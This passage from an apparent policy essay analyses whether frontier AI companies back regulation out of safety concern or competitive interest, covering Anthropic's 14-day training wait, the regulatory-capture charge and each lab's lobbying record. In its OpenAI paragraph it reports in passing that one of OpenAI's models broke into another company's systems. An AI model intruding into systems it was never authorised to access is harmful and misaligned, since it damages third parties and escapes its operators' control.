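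Anthropic has also started a shorter wait of its own, which lasts 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

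The difference between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days together fits a company that ranks R above P and dislikes S. We can roughly estimate how much competition adds to the burden of waiting if we assume that each day brings the same benefit, while the burden of each further day grows in proportion to the days already waited. A company that chooses 14 days alone and 60 to 90 together then finds waiting about four to six times as burdensome when its rivals don't wait. This probably overstates the difference, because each day should also bring more safety when everyone waits. Both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt would produce this pattern.

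The fourth test remains open. On licensing, blocking and state laws, the essay is stronger than the draft Anthropic was circulating a few weeks earlier. Anthropic may have learned from the criticism, or it may still ask for less in private than in public. The next text it sends to Congress should help show which.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture strictly means that an industry controls its own regulator, but people in this dispute mostly use the phrase to mean rules that protect big companies from small ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, used it that way against Amodei's November plan. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

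The arithmetic behind this is sound. A compliance bill of $10 million a year is 0.05% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion and 25% for one that sells $40 million. But the argument works only if the small company has to comply. Amodei's principles cover companies at or near the frontier, Lehane wants to exempt startups and small developers, and the leaked draft included a revenue test of $500 million. A startup would face the costs only once it was no longer small. (Sacks could fairly reply that exemptions are easy to promise in an essay and harder to write. Some safety advocates also want rules for smaller models, because people can download and alter them.)

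Another sign of a company's motive is how much it would lose under the rule it supports. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a law that delays it by 60 days costs the company about $1.6 billion in sales, which is a high price for keeping out a few startups. Capture is a good explanation when a company wants paperwork its rivals can't afford, but a weaker one when it wants the government to be able to stop the company's own training, unless it expects the government to stop its large competitors more often.

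Investors' reactions could help show whether a rule would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. If it would, the company's shares should rise on news that the rule has become more likely, and its rivals' shares should fall. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of Amodei's essay, according to Parekh. That alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic announced several other things at the same time and investors may not have expected Congress to act. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with Alphabet's on days when a bill clears or dies in committee.

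Safety advocates worry about something closer to capture in the strict sense. Under the leaked draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped for more work would still have a reason to be lenient. Licensed evaluators like those Amodei proposed in November would be harder to capture, especially if someone other than the company chose them.

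### What each company's record supports

Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting rules for all developers. It opposed the ban on state laws, gave money to candidates who favour safeguards, and has now asked for limits that would set it back considerably. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic is in deadlock over a slowdown, though Amodei's opposition to a full pause means it may well be in deadlock over a pause. The leaked draft lowers my confidence somewhat, because it suggests that Anthropic may choose a law that keeps it safe from the government over one strong enough to restrain its rivals.

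OpenAI's position has moved further. Its opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 requests for relief from state rules fit deadlock, while its statements since September 2026 fit a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Its payoffs may have changed, since one of its models had broken into another company's systems in the meantime. But OpenAI also faced alarmed employees, an angry public and a stronger Anthropic, which would give even a company in deadlock reasons to sound more cautious. Endorsing a federal bill that could block its own training would be much better evidence of a change in payoffs than anything it has done so far.

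Google's record is too thin to classify. It opposed SB 1047, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were pushing for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. It also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes safety commitments. On 30 November Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but that principle is too general to show what Google would give up.

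Meta's record looks most like deadlock. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. In 2025 it also set up its own political committees, with tens of millions of dollars, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. But Meta may object to state and European rules because they would not bind all its competitors, or because it thinks these particular rules are badly written. It could show that one of these is the reason by backing a federal limit that applied to everyone.
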